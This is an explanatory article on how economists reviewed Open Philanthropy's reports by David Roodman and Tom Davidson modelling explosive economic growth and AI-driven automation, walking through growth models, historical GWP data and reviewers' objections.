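# How economists received Open Philanthropy's models of explosive growth and AI takeoff

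## The three reports and the economics needed to read them

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropic funder whose causes include farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2020 and 2023 it published three modelling reports by two of its analysts, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, on how fast the world economy might grow and how abruptly AI might change it. The analysts took most of their methods from growth economics, which tries to explain why output rises over decades and centuries. Their results were far outside the range that growth economists usually forecast. Several economists wrote responses, some of them long.

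Open Philanthropy has to divide its money between causes. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, wrote that it wanted to know how large AI's effect on society might be and how soon it might come. A larger and nearer effect would strengthen the case for spending on AI risks. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already drafted a forecast for "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that makes gross world product (GWP), the total value of final goods and services produced in the world in a year, grow at roughly 20–30% a year. She put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

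Davidson granted that these were high probabilities for an extraordinary claim, and economics seemed a natural place to look for a reason to reject them. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive this century if growth stayed at about 3% a year until 2100, so strong economic grounds for expecting such growth would count against these probabilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, prompted Davidson to investigate. The 2021 report therefore began as a check on whether economics rules out transformative AI this century, and showing that it doesn't is much easier than showing that such AI will arrive.

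### The reports and their authors

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, asked whether we can learn anything about the future from the mathematical shape of past growth. He fitted a model that includes randomness to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, then ran it forward. In the fitted model, output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman called this an impossible future implied by a good description of the past. He did not offer it as a forecast, but concluded from it that the range of possible futures is wide. He built on earlier long-run studies by Michael Kremer (1993) and Robin Hanson (2000), and borrowed the mathematics of randomness from financial economics, which uses it to price options.

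A year later Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked how likely explosive growth is before 2100, defining it as GWP growing by more than 30% a year. He put the probability at more than 10%, based on a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth then follows. These numbers are lower bounds, and in an appendix to the report he gave his own estimate of about 30% for explosive growth in output per person lasting more than ten years. He added that on a different day he might say 15% or 60%. He also gave a probability of at least 25% to stagnation, in which the world economy will by 2100 double only every 50 years or so.

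Davidson used a simulation, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, to estimate how sudden AI takeoff would be. He measured this as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median was about three years. His personal range ran from about four months at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th.

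Davidson did not train as an economist. His staff profile at Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, lists a first-class master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford, and jobs as a data scientist at a startup and a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Before the growth report, he had used analogies with earlier technologies to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, and put the probability at about 20% by 2100. In 2022, for Open Philanthropy's global health grantmaking, he estimated what society gains from a little extra spending on research and development, using a method taken largely from the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers.

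### Outside readers of the 2021 report

Davidson was writing about economic models from outside the field, so he needed economists to check his work. He sent out drafts with a list of questions, which appear in the economist Anton Korinek's review, *Comments on GWP Growth*. Davidson asked whether 30% growth by 2100 was a sensible way to frame the problem, which considerations were missing, and whether it is really hard to build a theory in which growth stays steady. He also asked for the strongest objections to models in which growth accelerates, when anyone should trust such models, and whether publication was the right next step. Korinek thought it was, and said he valued the report most for the questions it posed.

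In the acknowledgements, Davidson thanked Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Chad Jones for comments, and Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Phil Trammell, Ben Garfinkel, Roodman and Carl Shulman for reviewing drafts in depth. The funder recruited Ben Jones, an economics professor at Northwestern University, as a reviewer, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Vollrath, Gaggl, Chad Jones, Korinek and Growiec are also academic economists. Trammell described himself in the interview *Phil Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI* as a doctoral student in economics at Oxford. Garfinkel and Shulman are better known for work on AI and its long-run consequences.

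The economists Davidson went to already thought the question worth asking, so they were not a random sample of the profession. Trammell and Korinek had together drafted a survey of the literature on AI and growth, and Ben Jones and Chad Jones had written one of the main papers on the subject with Philippe Aghion.

Open Philanthropy published the eight reviews whose writers gave permission. Chad Jones's comments are not among them. Ben Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl and another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had read the final version. Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel had read earlier drafts, and Davidson rewrote a good deal afterwards, so some of their complaints may concern passages that no longer exist.

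Gaggl, whose review was posted unsigned as *Comments from reviewer*, reported spending about seven hours reading, thinking and writing. Korinek noted that he had not gone through the whole report in detail, but he still suggested a change that Davidson adopted. The draft had put most of its weight on whether labour grows with output, and Korinek proposed a more general condition that covers every input an economy can build up. Davidson liked the framing and edited the report to match. Ben Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely. *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* sets out his reasons over several pages. Davidson wrote a long reply, and publishing the disagreement in full was unusual and useful.

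### Growth in small numbers

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year, and the quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. At 2% a year a quantity doubles in 35 years, at 3% in a little over 23, and at 30% in about two years and eight months. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 3% is roughly twice its old size after 25 years, while one growing at 30% is roughly 700 times its old size. GWP equals population multiplied by average income, so if population grows by 1% and average income by 2%, GWP grows by about 3%.

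A production function is a rule for calculating an economy's output from its inputs. The usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour, and technology, meaning the stock of ideas about how to use the other two. Suppose that 100 machines and a fixed workforce produce 100 units a year, and that every doubling of the machines raises output by 26%. Machines are an accumulable input, meaning that people can increase the stock by reinvesting output. Suppose also that a fifth of output goes into new machines, that each machine takes one unit of output to make, and that a tenth of the existing machines wear out every year.

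The same workers have to run all the machines, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. With 100 machines, they build 20 more and lose 10. With 200 machines, they produce 126 units, build 25 machines and lose 20. At about 283 machines, they build 28 and lose 28, so growth stops.

Lasting growth in such an economy has to come from another source. In an exogenous growth model, economists assume that technology improves at some rate, say 2% a year, and in the long run income per person grows at that rate. Davidson found that most of the published projections of GWP to 2100 he consulted treat technology this way, and that all of them also take labour from outside the model, often from United Nations population forecasts. The projections are reasonable as extrapolations, but they do not test whether the 2% will last, because it is one of their assumptions.

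An endogenous growth model includes an explanation of where improvements in technology come from, and this makes returns to scale important. If a firm builds a second factory identical to the first and staffs it the same way, output doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. Ideas differ from machines, as Paul Romer stressed in 1990, because both factories can use the same design at once. If engineers also improve the design so that each factory makes twice as much, then doubling workers, machines and technology has quadrupled output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

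As Korinek pointed out, the returns to the accumulable inputs taken together determine the path of growth. Suppose a stock of these inputs worth 100 yields output of 100, people reinvest a fifth of output, and nothing wears out.

| Returns to the accumulable inputs | Output once the stock has doubled to 200 | Yearly growth of the stock, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 126 | 20%, then 12.6% |
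| Constant | 200 | 20%, then 20% |
| Increasing | 220 | 20%, then 22% |

With increasing returns, the growth rate rises to 24.2% after the next doubling and 26.6% after the one following, and each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the size of the economy and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth stays steady only if output is exactly 200, since at 199 it would eventually fade and at 201 it would eventually become explosive. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition, and there is little reason to expect it to be met unless something in the economy keeps the number at 200.

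Semi-endogenous growth models, which Chad Jones introduced in 1995, explain steady growth differently. In these models, new ideas come from research but become harder to find. Suppose one 10% improvement in technology takes a year's work from 100 researchers, the next from 110, and the one after that from 121. A team that stays at 100 people will progress ever more slowly, and to make one such improvement every year it has to grow by 10% a year. Income growth therefore depends on growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately on population growth. Davidson assigned a probability of about 75% to an explanation of this kind for the steady growth of the recent past. He also thought stagnation likely if AI disappoints, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers should slow with it.

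The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the price of machines relative to wages leads firms to use about 2% more machines per worker; with an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more. The difference has large effects when machines become very plentiful. For example, suppose 100 workers and 100 machines together produce 100 units, with equal weight on each input. If the elasticity is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output to 198, and adding more machines can never raise it past 200. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase raises output to about 3,000, and 400 machines with no workers could produce the original 100 units.

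When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one becomes a bottleneck. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first billion high-quality laptops, given to the workers who would gain most from them, raise output noticeably. Once there are ten billion, another billion add almost nothing because nobody is free to use them. AI that could do whatever a person does with a laptop would remove that limit. Whether AI would actually push the elasticity above 1 across the whole economy is an empirical question.

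### The record that every model has to fit

Since 1900, income per person at the economic frontier, the group of countries with the highest incomes and most advanced technology, has grown at about 2% a year. The United States is usually used to represent the group. Wars and the Great Depression disrupted growth, but it returned to about the same rate, which multiplies income about elevenfold over 120 years. Davidson saw no sign of acceleration in these figures and some sign of slowing since 2000.

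Earlier growth must have been far slower, and we can infer this without good ancient data. Ben Jones makes the argument, which he credits to the economist Lant Pritchett. People below a certain income starve, and Jones puts present American income per person at about 100 times that level. If income had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been at the starvation level about 230 years ago, near the end of the eighteenth century. People were alive before then, so for most of history growth in income per person must have been close to zero. Growth in world output has also sped up over a longer period. Davidson cites rough estimates that ten thousand years ago GWP took around 3,000 years to double, while it now takes 20 to 30.

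A growth model has to fit both halves of this record. A model that assumes constant 2% growth is wrong about nearly all of history, and one in which growth always speeds up doesn't match the period with the best data. Economists disagree about whether growth climbed gradually over thousands of years or stayed near zero until it jumped in the nineteenth century, and the early figures are too uncertain to settle the question.

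## Extrapolating twelve thousand years of accelerating growth

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tried to describe millennia of slow growth and centuries of fast growth with a single equation. He called this an outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for a forecast that ignores the particulars of a case and relies on how similar cases turned out. The inside view, as he described it, is that population growth will slow, poorer countries will finish catching up, and world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He didn't think the outside view should replace the inside view, but he wanted to see how much the two differed.

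### The data and the growth rule

Roodman's preferred series gives GWP in 1990 dollars at 36 dates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, only eight of them before the year 1. Each value is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. The population figures up to 1400 come from one reference book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and most of the later ones come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence, to get $1.6 billion. His figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion.

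Estimates of ancient incomes rest largely on assumption. Maddison estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000, and Roodman let income rise and fall with population between dates like these. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. Roodman points out this weakness, and when fitting his model he gave the earliest dates about a third of the weight of modern ones.

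The rule he fitted makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. In its simplest form it is g = aY^b, where g is the growth rate, Y is GWP, and a and b are numbers to estimate. If b is 0, growth is steady. If b is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, and if b is 0.5, it multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4. Any b above zero gives hyperbolic growth, so the main conclusion doesn't require a precise estimate of b.

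The rule has some basis in economics. Roodman began with a standard production function and let people reinvest output in every input, including population and technology. The economy then almost always decays or accelerates instead of growing steadily, and as it accelerates, each input comes to follow a one-variable rule like the one above. Growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Roodman measures this difficulty with a number that is zero if past discoveries leave research as productive as before, and negative if they make it less productive. In his example, the economy still tends to explode as long as the number is above −9. He adapted estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the United States since 1930 and got about −3.

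### Why the rule gives a finite date

If the growth rate g equals aY^b, output Y rises each year by g × Y, which is aY^(1+b). The quantity Z = Y^(−b) shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule, Z changes each year by −b × Y^(−b−1) × aY^(1+b), which simplifies to −ab. Z therefore falls at a constant rate from its current value of Y₀^(−b), where Y₀ is today's output, and reaches zero after Y₀^(−b)/(ab) years, when Y becomes infinite. Since today's growth rate g₀ is aY₀^b, this time equals 1/(b × g₀) years.

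With b = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year today, output in the model becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, and the next three take 13.8, 9.8 and 6.9. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 67 years. Steady growth at 3% would give fewer than three doublings in that time.

The same mathematics has produced a bad forecast before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population had followed the curve for centuries but left it within a decade of publication. As Roodman notes, world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

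### The fit and its failures

In Roodman's full equation, growth at each instant equals aY^b, minus a small allowance for depreciation, plus a random shock. A shock changes the level of output and therefore all later growth, so an early invention of the wheel, or a plague, can move the takeoff by thousands of years. He chose the form of the shocks for convenience, because it makes Y^(−b) follow a process already familiar in finance. This let him calculate exactly how probable each GWP figure is, given the one before. He then used maximum likelihood to find the parameter values that make the recorded series most probable. He warns that, because of the form he chose for the shocks, he may have misjudged how random history has been.

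His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the actual series stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths the fitted model generates from 10,000 BCE. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. If he starts the series a million years ago, or uses annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, the median lies between 2041 and 2073.

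A probability like 1 in 10^69 holds only if the equation is right, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. The table compares the growth rate that the fitted rule gives without shocks, at nine levels of output, with growth over the following period in Roodman's series. Both can be calculated from his published figures.

| Period | GWP at the start (billion 1990 dollars) | Growth under the fitted rule at the start | Recorded growth over the period |
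|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 22 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| 1–1000 CE | 78 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 8,407 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 27,133 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The rule predicts growth that is too slow for the industrial era and too fast for recent decades. It predicts that growth nearly tripled between 1960 and 2010, when it actually fell. Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and running it forward. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and the four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random, but a statistical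 test rejects this in his preferred fit to the whole series (p = 0.007).

The model overestimates recent growth, which brings its predicted date forward by more than thirty years. At 2019 output, the fitted rule gives growth of about 7%, against 2.9% in the data. With b = 0.55, the formula 1/(b × g) gives about 25 years from 2019 at 7% growth, which is close to Roodman's median of 2047. At 2.9% growth, it gives about 62 years, or 2081. The later date is still within this century, but it assumes that growth starts accelerating again immediately.

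The date has also moved later as data have come in. Using data only through 2000, Roodman got a median of 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data moved it sixteen years later. With an alternative series by the economist Brad DeLong, also through 2000, the median was 2022.

Growth economists usually study income per person, which the equation predicts much less well. When fitted to GWP per person since 10,000 BCE, it gives a median predicted date for the explosion of about 6800 BCE. Roodman had warned that a one-variable model suits this series poorly, since population and output affect each other and people cannot reinvest the ratio between them. This seems a fair defence of his choice of GWP. But most of the rise in GWP before 1800 came from population growth, so the long record contains little evidence about how living standards accelerate.

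### Instability and the version with natural resources

Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model was outside the conditions in which it works, and suggested what it might be missing. Innovations take time to spread, so a real economy would become extremely large rather than infinite. The model also fixes how much output people invest in each input, although they would surely change their behaviour if growth became extraordinary. It also ignores the economy's dependence on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

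To explore the last of these, he added natural resources to a simulated economy that already had labour, capital, skills and technology. Resources renew by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up. Because of this renewal, takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than it would with a fixed stock. But as output shoots up, production drains resources much faster than they recover, and when they run out, output falls to zero.

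Roodman's simulation has the same kind of acceleration as the models that predict infinite output, but it never reaches infinity. So the impossibility of infinite output, which would lead many people to reject any model of accelerating growth, isn't enough to rule out the whole class. The simulation isn't a forecast of collapse, because Roodman chose these numbers for illustration and nobody in it economises when resources run short.

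Roodman concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might spike, collapse, or do one after the other. He thought that any stable model of the very long run will be unrealistic. This is open to question, because it rests on the claim that steady growth needs special assumptions. When Davidson asked Korinek about these knife-edge conditions, Korinek replied that any theory with predictive power imposes restrictions of that sort. Newtonian physics, for example, imposes very strict ones. For Korinek, it matters only whether the restriction is plausible and fits the evidence, and steady growth does fit income per person in the United States since 1900.

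### Whether one tenfold rise is a precedent for another

Economists have published very little about Roodman's paper. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists it as a working paper. Roodman thanked Chad Jones and Garfinkel for comments on earlier versions, but Jones does not appear to have published his. Economists discussed this kind of extrapolation mostly in their reviews of Davidson's 2021 report, which draws on the same history.

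Davidson made a simpler argument from that history. World growth had once risen from about 0.3% to about 3% a year, so he argued that another tenfold rise, to 30%, had some precedent. Ben Jones objected that the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of ancient growth rate. If growth was once 0.1%, it has risen thirtyfold; if it was 0.03%, a hundredfold; and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. By the same reasoning, growth of 300% a year, or infinite growth, would also have a precedent. The increase in percentage points is about three whichever ancient rate is chosen, and history has no example of a rise close to the 27 points that Davidson's scenario needs.

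Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise can't be ruled out. The other replies that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient figure, that the evidence only shows growth can rise by 0.3 points, and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. Growth did later rise tenfold, as the first economist had thought possible.

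The example is a good answer to anyone who treats the largest past increase as a limit. It does little to show that we should expect tenfold rises, because Davidson chose a date that we know preceded one. But the argument does support his claim, which was only that people shouldn't dismiss 30% growth out of hand.

Davidson also proposed making the ratio less arbitrary by counting only growth rates that societies kept up through several consecutive doublings of GWP. This excludes zero, so the ratio stays finite, but it doesn't single out a tenfold increase. In Roodman's series, output doubled between five and six times from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, at an average of 0.04% a year, and nearly four times from 1950 to 2019, at 3.9% a year, which is about a hundred times as fast.

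Jones also worried about the scale of 30% annual growth. By his rounding, it would multiply income by about 1,000 in 25 years, while American income today is about 100 times the starvation level. He concluded that those 25 years would have to contain ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into feeding more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to compare ten years at 30% with the last hundred years at 3%, which involve similar amounts of progress. Jones called this a fair point and accepted he might have overstated the comparison.

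Jones and Davidson still differed mainly over how long explosive growth would last. Jones calculated that a century of 30% annual growth would multiply income by about 250 billion, which he thought practically the same as a singularity. He found a shorter period, perhaps a decade, more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less likely the longer it has to last. His definition of explosive growth sets an annual rate but no minimum duration, so a short burst would satisfy it. Roodman's curve, in contrast, requires the growth rate to keep rising.

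### A smooth curve or a single jump

Korinek doubted that any curve fitted to the past could be trusted this far. He wrote that growth models are high-level summaries of processes that nobody fully understands, so nobody knows how long the models will hold. He compared economic growth to the size of living things. Organisms were single cells for billions of years, then multicellular life appeared, and by the time of the dinosaurs the largest animals seemed to be growing along an accelerating curve. Someone who extrapolated that curve would now expect animals tall enough to grasp the moon.

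The comparison shows how easily a regularity can end. Davidson accepted the comparison and changed his report to say that all its growth models might omit something important. Roodman could accept most of it too, since he also expects the curve to break. Neither argument shows how fast growth could get before a limit stops it. Korinek himself thought people should take accelerating growth seriously over periods that matter to humans, though not for ever. He put some weight on steady growth, some on acceleration, and a significant amount on neither lasting.

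He preferred to explain the past by treating industrialisation as a structural break, a change in the relationships that produce growth. Economists have some models in which growth builds up continuously and others in which it switches from one regime to another.

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, is the main source for the first kind. In Roodman's summary, Kremer assumed that technology advances faster when there are more people to have ideas, and that population grows until it has used up the gain, leaving income per person at subsistence. If 10 million people improve farming by 1% in a century, 20 million would improve it by 2%, so the larger population also grows faster. Kremer tested this on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. His exponent, which corresponds to Roodman's b, was 1.22, meaning that the growth rate rose slightly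 more than in proportion to population.

Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas depends on births, so it should weaken once richer families have fewer children. Roodman's low values since 1990 look much like this weakening. He counters that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. That would be odd if population were the only driver of growth, but less so if a rising share of people went into research, which can make up for slower population growth for as long as the share can keep rising.

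Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain the same history as a switch between two methods of production, one that needs land and one that doesn't. While technology is poor, only the first is worth using, and population growth absorbs any improvement because land is fixed. When the second method becomes productive enough, firms adopt it. Land no longer limits growth, and income per person settles into steady growth. The switch happens once, and nothing in the model makes growth accelerate again.

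In world totals, a switch like this can look like smooth acceleration. If an old sector produces 99 units and grows by 0.1% a year, and a new one produces 1 unit and grows by 2%, their combined output grows by 0.12% at first, 0.2% after a century, 0.7% after two and 1.5% after three. It would be easy to fit an accelerating curve to those 300 years. But the growth rate can never exceed 2%, and after four centuries it has reached 1.9% and is levelling off.

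In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examined whether the ancient evidence can distinguish between the two accounts. He accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well. He judged most premodern figures extremely unreliable, and as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single source. According to Roodman, Kremer relied on McEvedy and Jones for that period, and Roodman uses their figures too. Other published population histories mostly agree with McEvedy and Jones to within 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the historians copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

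Roodman checked whether errors in the early data could explain his result. When he cut the earliest GWP figure by almost two thirds, and later ones by progressively less, b fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. When he raised the figures by corresponding factors, b rose to 0.62 and the date moved to 2043. The result therefore holds even if the early figures contain large errors in the same direction. This doesn't answer Garfinkel, who doubts the shape of the early series more than its general level.

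Roodman's own figures give some support to that doubt. Output grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE, but by only 0.04% a year over the first thousand years CE, about the same as the average for the ten thousand years before the year 1. Random shocks around an accelerating trend could produce this pattern, but so could growth that had no such trend until some time after 1000. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky still thought the past data fit acceleration reasonably well, but he called the fit ambiguous. Garfinkel's argument about the data seems stronger, although poor data can't establish either a single jump or a smooth curve.

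Even if past growth came in jumps rather than along a smooth curve, another jump could still follow. Hanson (2000) modelled the past as a series of separate growth modes, each much faster than the last, with the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions as the transitions. From these he projected another mode, in which output would double in a matter of days. Three transitions are a very small sample, but anyone who thinks growth came in jumps still needs a reason to believe that the industrial revolution was the last. Hansen and Prescott's model doesn't provide one, because they built it to explain the past and so didn't include a third method of production.

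Korinek was more cautious. He argued that if much faster growth depends on another structural break, such as AI that can substitute for labour, we can't predict its timing from the existing growth process. Doing so would require a slow underlying trend in which technology had become a steadily better substitute for workers over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data. He thought growth models were more useful for identifying what would have to change, namely the returns to accumulable inputs.

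## Treating AI as labour that can be accumulated

Roodman's equation fits the centuries in which growth sped up, but it doesn't explain why growth stopped speeding up in the twentieth century. Davidson proposed an explanation in his 2021 report, which led him to a condition under which growth could accelerate again. Like Kremer, he thought growth had sped up for most of history because more people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. He called this the ideas feedback loop. The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as incomes rose (the demographic transition). Since then, extra output has gone into making people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

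If AI could do all human work, people could spend output on AI workers, as they now spend it on machines, and assign some of those workers to research, which would raise output further. Labour could then be accumulated, as it was before 1880, and Davidson expected by default that growth would accelerate as it had then.

If the loop is real, places with more people should have discovered more. Kremer tested this on five regions that had no contact with one another 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Modern countries make a poor test because small ones use ideas from large ones. Belgium, in an example Davidson takes from Chad Jones, doesn't grow mainly through Belgian inventions. The five regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But five cases is a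 small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

### The production function and the idea equation

Davidson goes through many growth models, most of which combine an equation for output with one for ideas. A typical equation for output is

Y = A × K^α × L^β × W^(1−α−β)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and W is a fixed supply of land and natural resources. The exponents are weights. If α is 0.4, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4%. The weights add up to 1, which gives constant returns to capital, labour and land together.

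New ideas come from research:

yearly increase in A = c × R × A^φ

Here R is research effort, c is a constant, and φ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × R / A^(1−φ). Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1−φ is about 3 for the United States. At that value, research effort must grow eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate. If only people do research, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%.

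The result changes when research effort can grow with output. Let w be the combined weight of all inputs that people can build from output, and suppose w is the same in production and research. If those inputs grow in proportion to output, Y is proportional to A × Y^w, and therefore to A^(1/(1−w)). Research effort is proportional to Y^w, and therefore to A^(w/(1−w)). Technological growth speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when w/(1−w) > 1−φ. The table applies this test with 1−φ = 3.

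| Inputs that people can build from output | w | w/(1−w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, at about their present weight | 0.4 | 0.67 | No acceleration |
| Machines, after much more automation | 0.75 | 3 | Threshold |
| Machines and AI workers, with land at 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | Acceleration |

Davidson thought machines alone were unlikely to reach a weight of 0.75 within two decades, but might by 2100. AI workers would take the economy far past the threshold immediately, because all of labour's weight would shift to inputs that people can build.

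Ideas may also have become harder to find during the twentieth century, which could have ended the acceleration even if birth rates had not fallen. Davidson checked this in models where only people do research. In these models, growth accelerates if population responds to output, and stays steady if population grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. This is true whether φ is −2 or 0.5 (Chad Jones's figure for the last ten thousand years). Davidson concluded that the demographic transition was the crucial change.

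His conclusion is less secure when machines also do research, as in the table. With φ at 0.5, the threshold is only 0.5, and machines would pass it at their present weight. A fall in φ could then have stopped the acceleration on its own. Davidson accepted that it is reasonable to be unsure about the cause. The claim about AI holds either way, since 9 is well above the higher threshold.

### How fast an automated economy would grow

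Growth can accelerate and still take a long time to reach 30% a year. In the simplest model of full automation, output no longer depends on land or human labour, so Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital including AI workers, and A is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose that people invest 25% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at a rate of 0.25A − 0.05 a year, and output grows at the same rate if A is constant.

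If A is 0.33, the capital stock is worth about three years of output and the economy grows by about 3% a year, which is about as fast as the world economy grows now. Even if people invested everything they produced, it would grow by only 28%. If A is 1.4, capital produces its own value in less than nine months and growth is 30%. So full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth in this example.

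Explosive growth therefore depends on raising A. If A grew by 2% a year, it would take 73 years to rise from 0.33 to 1.4. At 10%, it would take 15 years. The ideas loop could produce the faster rate, because a growing number of AI workers could do research.

A also rises if AI workers become cheaper to build. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), includes a model in which firms choose between ordinary equipment and robots that can each do a worker's job. If equipment has a weight of one third, a tenfold fall in the cost of a robot multiplies A by about 4.6. In the illustration, this would raise growth from 3% to 33%.

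In the same model, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot. Capital per worker rises as an economy gets richer, so robots eventually become worth building even if they never get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come at some point if someone can build such machines at some price, but the argument doesn't show when.

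### From the condition to a probability

Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI would be developed by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth would follow. He counted AI as sufficiently capable if it greatly sped up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology, even if it didn't replace people perfectly.

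Davidson relied on forecasts of whether advanced AI would arrive by 2080. In a survey of AI practitioners, the average probability of AI that would allow full automation was about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was framed. Cotra put the probability of human-level AI at about 70%, and Davidson's earlier estimate was about 15%. If explosive growth then had a one-third chance of following, these forecasts would give it an overall probability of between 5% and 23%.

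The figure of one third is a judgement about everything the models omit, such as regulation, the supply of materials, slow physical experiments and tasks that AI can't do. Economists had most to say about this part of the estimate. Davidson put the chance that a bottleneck of this kind would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

Davidson also relied on the idea equation when he gave stagnation, meaning growth of about 1.4% a year, a probability of at least 25%. Without capable AI, research effort would grow more slowly as population growth slowed. One projection he cites has income per person growing by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, before allowing for slower population growth. He gave a probability of about 25% to frontier income per person continuing to grow at 2% a year, although he puts it at about 20% elsewhere in the report.

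Other experts' forecasts imply that explosive growth is much less likely. In a 2018 survey, the mean forecast for growth in world income per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and no respondent gave even a 10% chance to an average above 6%. Davidson took this as evidence against his view but saw weaknesses in it. The respondents had received growth data only from 1900 onwards and no information about mechanisms such as advanced AI, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their forecasts also reflect what they expected overall, not what they would expect if AI could do all human work.

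### The economists' verdict on the conditional claim

Korinek thought it might be a stretch to describe advanced AI as labour. Davidson adopted a restatement in terms of returns to all accumulable inputs, under which it doesn't matter whether AI counts as labour. Korinek added that constant returns are enough for growth to accelerate if something outside the model, such as population, is also growing. In the Y = AK illustration, for example, returns to capital are constant, but growth accelerates if technology, A, improves by 2% a year.

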